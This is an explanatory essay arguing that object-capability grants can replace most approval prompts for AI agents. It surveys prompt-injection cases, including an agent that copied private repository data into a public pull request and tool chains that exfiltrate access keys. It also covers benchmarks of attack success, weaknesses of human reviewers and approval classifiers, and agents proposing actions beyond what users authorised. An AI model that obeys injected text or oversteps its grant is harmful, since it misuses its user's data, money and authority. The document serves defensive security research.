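# Object-capability security as an alternative to consent prompts for AI agents

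## What agents may do today, and what a capability is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. People use agents to answer mail, edit files, pay bills and write code, which requires access to somebody's accounts and machines. Developers usually let an agent use whatever its user may use, and show the user a dialog to approve some actions before they happen. Object-capability security is an older approach, from research on operating systems and programming languages. A program starts with no access, receives unforgeable references to particular things, such as one file, and can act only on those things. If an agent holds only the references its task needs, most of the dialogs become unnecessary.

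### How an agent acts, and with whose authority

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer describes a set of functions, or tools, in its prompt. The model uses one by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the function and its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the rest of the cycle. An execution layer sends the call to a local function, a cloud service or a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data), and the result is added to the model's context for the next step. The loop ends when the model answers in ordinary text. Nobody fixes the sequence of calls beforehand, which makes agents useful but their needs hard to predict.

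Suppose an agent has access to 12,000 files, a mailbox and a shell, which is a program that runs any command typed into it. Its user writes, "Summarise the three supplier contracts in this folder and email the summary to Dana." For this task, the agent only needs to read three files, create one file for the summary and send one message to one address, all within 15 minutes. That access is the task's minimal grant, where a grant is the set of capabilities an agent gets for one task, with limits on time and number of uses. But the agent can also read the other 11,997 files, email any of them to anyone, and delete all 12,000 through the shell.

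The gap comes from how people set agents up. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) observes that an agent usually gets more access than any one task needs, because it may need different tools depending on what the user asks. According to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan), companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials when they configure it, covering every tool its role might call for. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) adds that the defaults of common agent frameworks conflate showing a tool to the model with authorising its use. Security researchers call this kind of access ambient authority, which a program can use because of whose account it runs under, without presenting any specific reference.

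Approval prompts are the usual check on an agent's authority. Before a tool call runs, the software shows the user the proposed action and waits for permission. The software has to enforce this wait because, as Muruaga points out, the model can ignore an instruction such as "always ask before deleting". A prompt doesn't reduce the agent's authority but has a person review some uses of it, so its value depends on whether that person can judge the proposed action and bothers to. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay, describes operating systems' experience with such prompts as "pretty dismal" because people learn to answer yes by reflex and many questions concern internal operations that users can't judge.

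Broad authority is dangerous even when the user is careful, because of prompt injection, in which text the model reads steers it toward actions the user did not ask for. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data, since the user's request and the contents of the files both reach it as text. If one of the supplier contracts contains a line asking the reader to forward the payroll folder to an outside address, the model may comply, using the user's own credentials. Alhindi recounts a case on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in which an agent reading the issues of a public repository found one with instructions to copy data from private repositories into a public pull request. The agent did so, which was possible because its access token covered every repository. Better training makes models harder to fool, but Muruaga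 argues that the security question is what the model has authority to do once it follows a bad instruction.

### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described access control as a matrix, and the matrix is still the easiest way to see what capabilities change. Each row stands for a domain, meaning a context in which a program runs and which gives it certain powers. Each column stands for an object to protect, such as a file or a process. The entry A[d, x] is the set of things that domain d may do to object x, and an empty entry means no access. Three programs on one machine might give this:

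| | Supplier contract | Payroll file | Message to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts agent | read | – | send |
| Payroll program | – | read, write | – |
| Backup program | read | read | – |

Most entries in a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole table is impractical, and Lampson discusses two ways of cutting it up. Going down a column gives the object's access control list. The supplier contract carries a list with "contracts agent: read" and "backup program: read" on it, and the system consults the list whenever a program asks for the contract. Going along a row gives the program's capabilities: the contracts agent holds the pairs (supplier contract, read) and (message to Dana, send). Each pair is a capability, and the row is a capability list, or C-list. (Lampson's text has "column" for the second case as well, but by its own labels a domain's entries form a row.)

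Every mainstream operating system uses the column form, and the lists mostly contain the names of people or accounts, so on most machines the first row of the table does not exist. An agent that the user starts runs in the user's row, where nearly every entry is full.

The two readings contain the same information when viewed as static pictures, but they differ when a program makes a request. Many people have concluded from the static view that it makes no difference which one a system uses, which capability researchers consider a myth.

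### One reference for naming and permission

In a list-based system, a request depends on a designation and an authority, which come from different sources. The program supplies the designation, which indicates the object it means and is usually a string such as a file path. The system determines the authority from the account the program runs under. Habitat Chronicles gives the example of a word processor. When the user picks a document in the Open dialog, the operating system gives the program the document's path, and the program passes that path back to open the file. The program could pass any other path instead, and the system would check only whether the user may open that file, not whether the user chose it.

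The operating system could instead open the chosen document itself and give the program the open file. The user would use the same dialog and answer no extra question, but the program could access only that document. The open file is a capability, an unforgeable reference that designates an object and authorises certain operations on it. Norm Hardy, who worked on early time-sharing systems, stated the rule as "don't separate designation from authority" after a compiler on one of those systems let a customer overwrite the billing records.

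Today the contracts agent's model writes a "read file" call with a path in it, and the call works for any file the user may read, even if the model copied the path from an injected instruction. With capabilities, trusted software would open the three contracts before the model starts and give it three handles, say c1, c2 and c3. A handle is the name an agent uses for a capability that trusted software holds for it. The model could still write "c7" or the path of the payroll file, but neither would work, because the software looks only in the agent's own list. The mail function would take a text and no recipient, since the capability already contains Dana's address. Someone who planted text in a contract could still influence the wording of the summary, but could no longer choose where it goes.

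In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn at MIT described computations that run inside a "sphere of protection" defined by a list of capabilities. A program used a capability by giving its position in the list, much as the contracts agent gives a handle. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder added the principle of least privilege, that a program should hold only the authority its job needs. Alhindi applies both ideas to agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls all access through capabilities and has machine-checked proofs of correctness. In Alhindi's team of accounts agents, the agent that reads supplier email has a channel to only one tool, the inbox, so it can't make a payment even if an email orders one. These capabilities cover whole functions, such as "pay", and stay fixed once the system starts, whereas the contracts task needs a capability limited to one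 address and one use.

Writers on capabilities prefer the word "authority" to "permission", and the distinction matters for agents. Habitat Chronicles explains that a Unix user has no permission to edit the system's password file but can run a program that edits it in a controlled way, and so has the authority to change one password. In the same way, the contracts agent can act through its shell, which reaches much more than one password. Restricting the file tool to three contracts achieves nothing if the shell can still open everything else.

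### How a program comes to hold a reference

In the object-capability model, the things a program uses are objects. Each object consists of state and the operations that others may invoke on it, and a reference to an object is the capability to use it. The model's strength is that there are few ways to get a reference. For example, a system might have three objects: a launcher L that starts tasks, a contract file C, and a summariser S.

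1. Initial conditions: when the system starts, L already holds a reference to C.
2. Creation: L creates S, and at that moment L holds the only reference to S.
3. Endowment: in creating S, L builds a reference to C into it, so that S has access to the contract from the beginning.
4. Passing: L, which holds references to both S and C, sends S a message that contains the reference to C.

(Habitat Chronicles counts three ways, because it treats initial conditions as a case of endowment.) There is no other way to get a reference. If S starts without C, it cannot get C by guessing a name or searching a directory, and an object that has C but no reference to S cannot pass C to S directly. This holds only if the platform guarantees that references cannot be forged and that an object can keep other objects from accessing the references it holds. C++ does not meet the first requirement, because a programmer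 can convert any integer into a pointer, which Java does not allow. The programming language E and the system interface of WebAssembly, a portable format for programs, follow the same approach.

Attenuation means deriving a more limited capability from an existing one, such as a read-only reference from one that also allows writing. Delegation means passing a capability to another program or agent. Revocation means disabling a capability after handing it out. A holder can do this by handing out a reference to a forwarding object and later switching the forwarder off. Confinement means that a program can affect or inform only those objects it has received references to.

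The minimal grant for the contracts task consists of five capabilities: three read-only references, one right to create a file, and one reference for sending a single message to Dana. All five expire after 15 minutes.

### AgentDojo and its measures

Researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, to test whether a restriction of this kind helps. It simulates an office workspace (with email, calendar and cloud drive), Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to an outside account. The benchmark puts the attacker's text in something the agent will read during the task, such as an email or a web page.

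The attacked cases are all the pairings of a user task with an attacker goal from the same setting. The first version had 629, and version 1.2.2 has 949. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, gives the breakdown for version 1.2.1, which has the same total: 560 in the workspace, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in Slack. All the growth is in the workspace, where the number of attacker goals rose from 6 to the 14 now listed in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a public reimplementation.

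Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes, either without an attack (benign utility, out of 97) or under attack (out of 949). Ordinary program code checks both by inspecting the simulated environment, because a language model judge might be fooled by the same injected text. Definitions of utility under attack vary slightly. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case as a success only if the attack left no side effects, whereas in *SecOPD* one run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

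Neither the attack success rate nor the number of benign tasks completed means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports a less extreme example. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the number of benign tasks completed fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. A second guard cut successful attacks to 2, with 22 benign tasks completed.

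An early experiment shows why a grant sometimes has to be narrower than a whole tool. Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose the tools it would need before it read anything untrusted, then removed the rest. Attack success fell to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only need to read data, while the attacks need to write it. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The contracts task has the same problem. Both the task and a theft require sending mail, so withholding the mail tool would block both. A capability to send mail only to Dana's address would allow the task and block the theft.

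Scores from different papers should be compared with care, because they can differ even for the same model and type of attack. For GPT-4o, the benchmark's leaderboard lists an attack success rate of 47.7%, while Inspect Evals measured 31.4%. The standard attack has also become less effective. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on an authorisation gateway, two current models with no added defence resisted it in all 20 banking cases tried. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar result on ten tasks, where the standard attack changed no model's behaviour but other planted text did. A low attack success rate on the standard attack is therefore only weak evidence that an agent is safe, and it doesn't show what the agent is permitted to do.

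A better test of permissions doesn't rely on the model behaving well. Muruaga inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had already given in. Under that test, an authorisation layer outside the model cut data theft from 75–100% to zero in all four settings, though it lowered utility by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two configurations tried. Alhindi reports that capabilities on seL4 cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 48% to 7%, and that the kernel still blocked 73% of attacks when the attacker controlled the agent's code. AgentDojo's tasks are short, though. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark, puts their average length at three steps, while the contracts task already takes five, since the agent must read three files, write one and send a message.

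## Measuring how much an approval prompt protects

An approval prompt fails when the user approves a dangerous action or refuses a safe one, so measuring it takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the user refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of safe actions that the user refuses. Someone who refuses one action in ten at random would average 10% on both rates without reading anything, so a prompt protects only to the extent that its catch rate exceeds its false refusal rate. Both rates can change as prompts repeat, so a good test also records how many prompts the user has already answered.

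Companies usually know the approval rate, not the catch rate. Suppose agents like the contracts agent propose 1,000 actions, two of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects only those two, for an approval rate of 99.8% and a catch rate of 100%. A user who always clicks yes has an approval rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero. Because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, researchers have to plant some to measure the catch rate.

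### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the programming agent Claude Code, reports such a test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The test compared people who answer permission prompts with a classifier, here a second language model that allows or blocks actions in their place. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

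The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked it in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other entries follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
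| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company that already uses the classifier also has people review every command, the number of dangerous commands stopped rises from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If a company that uses only approval prompts adds the classifier, the number rises from 143 to 943.

People refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the two checks had failed independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some harmful commands are apparently hard for both people and the classifier to detect, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate how much protection a second check adds.

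Testers caught fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and other differences between short and long sessions may explain part of the drop. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands about as often, refusing 5% of dangerous ones is hardly better than refusing at random.

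When users catch a smaller share of dangerous actions as prompts accumulate, asking more often can protect less. Suppose a session has 100 actions, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point, and the user catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the system asks about every action, the user has an 11% chance of catching the dangerous one. If a filter instead selects ten actions to ask about, and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time, the chance rises to 15% with a tenth of the prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models tiring reviewers and did not test people, also finds that the safest policy asks about fewer actions than it could.

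### Limits of the test, and what users do in practice

With 1,053 people, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the main doubts are about the design. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. But people may also take more care than usual when they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so people might catch subtler ones less often.

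Anthropic also built the classifier that performed best in the comparison. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the company's report, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. The test also provides little evidence about careful experts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

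The company's data from ordinary use suggest that inattention is common outside the study too. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be appropriate if nearly all the commands are safe, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The gap suggests that users think harder about a plan than about a single command, though it doesn't measure security, because people reject plans for many reasons, including disagreements about design. This matters for capabilities because users would give their consent when granting them for a task.

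Many users have also turned off some or all prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts bypassed.

These choices do not show that users trust the agent. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without prompting, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information to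 decide.

### Tests in which people expected bad actions

People catch a much larger share of threats when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a public browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were being tested.

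In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of these out-of-scope actions and 5.9% of the actions the task required.

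| Test | Share of bad actions | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | one prompt per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Wauters's game | about 34% | about 66% | 43–59% for three harmless commands |

The tests differ in too many ways, including what counts as "bad", to attribute the whole gap to expectation. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which the task had not requested but many users would welcome. Excluding that call, their catch rate is about 68%. Still, the game and Yan's study are poor guides to daily work, where a user may answer hundreds of prompts without meeting a dangerous action.

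The game is more useful for comparing commands. Players approved 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35.0% of those that read credentials or other files outside the task. The harmful command they approved most often, at 64.7%, was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever command the project's settings file stores under the name "analyze". In the game, that command sent data to an outside server, as the log just above the prompt showed. The prompt itself showed only a designation, the script's name, and players had to work out what authority they would grant by approving it.

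Vigilant players sometimes blocked safe commands too. While 35.2% of all players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time.

Another part of Yan's experiment casts doubt on the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. A group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were prompted about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because some of this group were recruited in a later round and their own rules determined which prompts they saw. Still,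 the result means that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself.

### What earlier research on warnings found

Habituation is the decline in attention to a warning or prompt as it repeats, and researchers measured it well before AI agents existed. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes a brain-imaging study that found a dramatic drop in activity in the visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested whether behaviour changes too. For three weeks, 102 students installed phone apps from a store that the researchers secretly controlled. The students had been told to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on the list.

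At the start, the students rejected 87% of these apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%. In a separate five-day brain-imaging experiment, Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

The decline very likely carries over to agents, because the students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, whereas Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The high starting level does not carry over, because a student only had to recognise four phrases, while an agent's user has to work out what a command will do. Varying a prompt's appearance may restore some attention, but it doesn't tell the user what the command does.

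People often didn't understand permission requests even when they read them. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android then showed before each installation. In both an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25, only 17% looked at the list. Of the 302 people who answered three questions about what permissions meant, 8 got all three right. Three laboratory participants volunteered that they used to read the list but had stopped. In a study of 45 people using Windows Vista and Windows 7, 69% did not correctly use and respond to User Account Control, the prompt that Windows shows before giving a program administrator rights.

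Browser warnings provide the main evidence that prompts can protect users. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings shown to people during normal browsing. Users ignored only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct. They ignored 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which often result from a harmless configuration mistake. They clicked through the most common kind of certificate warning most often (81.8%) and fastest, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. Requiring extra clicks seemed to deter few people. So warnings can work when they are rare and usually right. Approval prompts for agents are frequent and usually concern something harmless, so they are more like the certificate warnings.

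Most of these studies did not consider that an attacker could exploit an agent's approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire a reviewer with requests, or to summarize a harmful action so that it looks harmless.

### Automatic approval by a classifier

Classifiers are now the main alternative to both prompts and capabilities. They remove most of the prompts, as capabilities would, but leave the agent's authority as broad as before. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by November 2026, Anthropic's version, auto mode, was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Sandboxes, which confine the agent's process, can also reduce prompts.

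Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing files inside the project need no check, while shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool results, which might contain injected instructions. A fast filter tuned to block when in doubt checks each action, and the model then reasons at more length about anything the filter flagged. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent if they seem to contain an attack.

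When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops. Auto mode also suspends broad rules, such as those that allow any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier classed the action as dangerous but treated a vague instruction as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

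The August report adds results for a later version, which also gets information such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. The attacks were meant to be hard, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and both percentages depend on which sessions the systems flagged.

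The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the company's Codex agent with a similar automatic reviewer. But even with no permission checks, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all the resistance came from the models, and the test provides little evidence about what auto mode's classifier adds. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials than to 720, and seeing no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

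Willison describes an attack that could be hard for any classifier to stop because its command looks like normal setup. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests, and that second package steals the user's data.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of the classifiers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, found a more basic weakness. It used maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete requests. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files from some experiments, and the agent also proposes deleting a colleague's. The three classifiers blocked 46%, 7% and 20% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively, and 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorised ones. Codex and Qwen Code therefore blocked authorised actions more often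 than out-of-scope ones, though chance could explain the difference between the two rates for all three classifiers.

Stronger models did not reliably help. One seemed to improve Claude Code's classifier, but only because it declined to give verdicts, which the product treats as blocks. The problem was missing information, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files and which part of the system the agent could change, the classifiers missed 8–26% of the same actions, and false refusals fell to 2–3%. In 384 new runs with such a sentence, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

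This supports the case for capabilities, because a grant states the scope of a task in a form that software can enforce. However, Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct, whereas a real user would have to write the limits or approve someone else's version. Even then, a classifier may not apply them. Codex's classifier approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually on the ground that they would do little damage.

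### How to test a prompt in use

A company can repeat the planted-command test on its own agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. For a permission prompt, the company would occasionally replace the displayed command with a dangerous one, make sure nothing runs regardless of the answer, and record the answer and the number of earlier prompts. The share of ordinary safe commands that users refuse is the false refusal rate. Planted commands should be rare, perhaps one per session, because people who expect them will look harder than they normally do.

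With 100 planted commands and a catch rate near 14%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. A test of that size can distinguish 14% from 60%, but not from 10%. A company that also uses a classifier should run it on the same commands, to count how many only the users caught.

Some of the planted actions should look harmless but exceed the task. For example, the contracts agent might read a fourth contract in a neighbouring folder, or also send the summary to Dana's assistant. Before the test, the designer has to decide whether the user's request permits each action. If the request doesn't make this clear, a wrong answer may reflect a missing rule, and the designer should count it separately from a failure to notice an obvious danger.

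## Finding where an agent can be a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Before replacing prompts with capabilities, a developer has to find where this could happen by comparing who chooses each action's target with whose authority the action uses.

### Hardy's compiler

In 1988, Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, gave the full story of the compiler that overwrote a time-sharing company's billing records.

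1. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could type the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. Hardy's team wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, they gave the compiler the right to write any file in its own directory.
3. The company kept its billing records in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.
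4. A user typed BILL's name as the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler could write in SYSX and opened the file. Debugging output replaced the billing records.

None of the obvious fixes worked. The compiler couldn't reject every file name in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't reject every name in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access there, and rejecting only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. Hardy points out that the code for writing the debugging file was correct until the team gave the compiler its new right. Connecting a new tool to an agent can likewise make an existing tool dangerous.

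Hardy's team then added a system call that let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the user's. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and resources other than files also needed protection.

With capabilities, the company would give the compiler a reference to STAT, and the user would pass it a reference to the output file on each run. The compiler would write statistics through the first reference and debugging output through the second. A user without access to BILL would have no reference to pass, and typing the file's name would do nothing. The compiler would not need access to the rest of SYSX.

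### Three questions about every argument

An auditor can ask three questions about each argument of each tool: who chose the value, whose authority the call uses, and what checks that this authority should apply to that value. In Hardy's case, the user chose the file name, the call used the compiler's authority, and nothing checked that this authority should apply to that file.

The first question is harder to answer for an agent, because the model writes every argument and may take the value from anything it has read. Before the contracts agent opens a contract, its arguments can depend only on the user's request and the file names in the folder. Once it has opened one, the supplier's text could influence any later argument.

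| Argument | Who can influence it | Authority used today | Check today | Under the minimal grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File to read | User, suppliers | User's access to 12,000 files | May the user read it? | One of three contracts |
| File to create | User, suppliers | User's right to write files | May the user write there? | One new file |
| Email recipient | User, suppliers | User's mailbox | Is it a valid address? | Always Dana |
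| Email body | User, suppliers | User's mailbox | None | Any text |
| Shell command | User, suppliers | Everything the user can do | None | No shell |

Suppliers should influence the message body, since the user asked for a summary of their contracts, but not the recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a check on the whole call can't make this distinction, and instead checks where each argument's value came from. The paper also sorts arguments by role, which is useful for the audit because destinations, commands and credentials need the closest look.

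Software can draft the list of roles, but a person should review it. Fan and colleagues' automatic labelling got 87.1% of argument roles right on 20 real MCP tools. In *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, a mailing-list discussion among capability researchers, Miller (2019) knew of no automated system for spotting likely confused deputies.

The authority an agent misuses doesn't always belong to the user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to see the salary database, but the agent has access because it also does administrative work. This requires no prompt injection, and it is closer to Hardy's example than most attacks on agents are.

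### What common frameworks check

Most developers build agents on a framework, a library that passes the model's calls to tools. In a June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. None of them checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised.

LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let the developer choose which tools the model sees. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", though it has nothing to do with object capabilities. When the model writes a call, LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments, checking at most that the arguments have the right form. Stripe's toolkit also lets the developer restrict the types of action and the access key, but within those limits it forwards whatever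 amount or customer the model supplies. Developers can add stricter checks, and Stripe's servers, whose code isn't public, may check more.

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated shop on LangChain and replaced the model with a script that issued a tool call to change the shop's payout account to "acct_ATTACKER_999". The value had the right form, so LangChain ran the tool and the account changed. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

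Real models do write such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which companies might use for high-volume work, attempted it in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. These are attempts in a sandbox, and the comparison between the two groups has no confidence interval. The injection's wording also matters. In a separate comparison, one model, GLM-4.7, attempted the action in 28% of trials when the injection was crude and in all of them when it seemed to serve the task.

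Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It refuses a call unless the operator's policy lists the tool, allows each restricted value and permits the amount of money. For some tools, it also requires a key that prevents the same action from running twice. ScopeGate refused the payout change because the policy listed only the merchant's own account. It also refused 48 hand-written attempts to evade it, such as using look-alike characters in a name, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacker model that received the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test.

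These tests all came from ScopeGate's author, and ten legitimate calls are too few to rule out a false refusal rate of 25%. The tests found a serious bug in an early version, which accepted the value "not a number" as an amount of money. ScopeGate is also limited by its design, because it compares values with a list that the operator wrote in advance, not with what the user wants in this task. If the list contains both Dana's address and an outside lawyer's, ScopeGate allows a message to either one, even if the agent chose the recipient because of a supplier's text.

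A second audit supports the main finding. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks limited a hijacked agent by default. MCP's authorisation rules gave partial protection, for example by tying each access token to one server. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells protection for agents, but anyone can check the frameworks' code.

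Approval prompts can repeat the frameworks' mistake by approving a tool without fixing its arguments. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked example in which a user's approval of an email reply permits the next "send" call with any arguments. If the model obeys a hostile email before the reply goes out, it can use up the approval by sending private data to the attacker, and the user's own reply then fails. If the approval covers only the exact reply, an attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing extra. An attacker who also sees their timing may still learn whether the private data is identical to the reply, because the reply goes out one step early if they match.

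### Authority pooled across servers

An audit also has to consider all of an agent's tools together. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay arguing for capabilities, describes an MCP client's authority as the union of what its servers provide. A client connected to servers for files, a database, email and a shell can use all four, and text that arrives through any of them can influence calls to any other. With four servers, there are 12 ordered pairs in which text from one server could cause misuse of another, and with ten servers there are 90.

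*Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes a malicious weather server that can't query the user's banking server but can instruct the model to do so. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that doesn't require a malicious server. A user asks for recent social media posts on a topic, and one post contains instructions for the agent to read a settings file containing access keys and email it to the attacker. The search, file and email tools all work as intended, so reviewing each one separately would miss the problem. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found that 1,062 of the tools, on 370 servers, could be used in such an attack.

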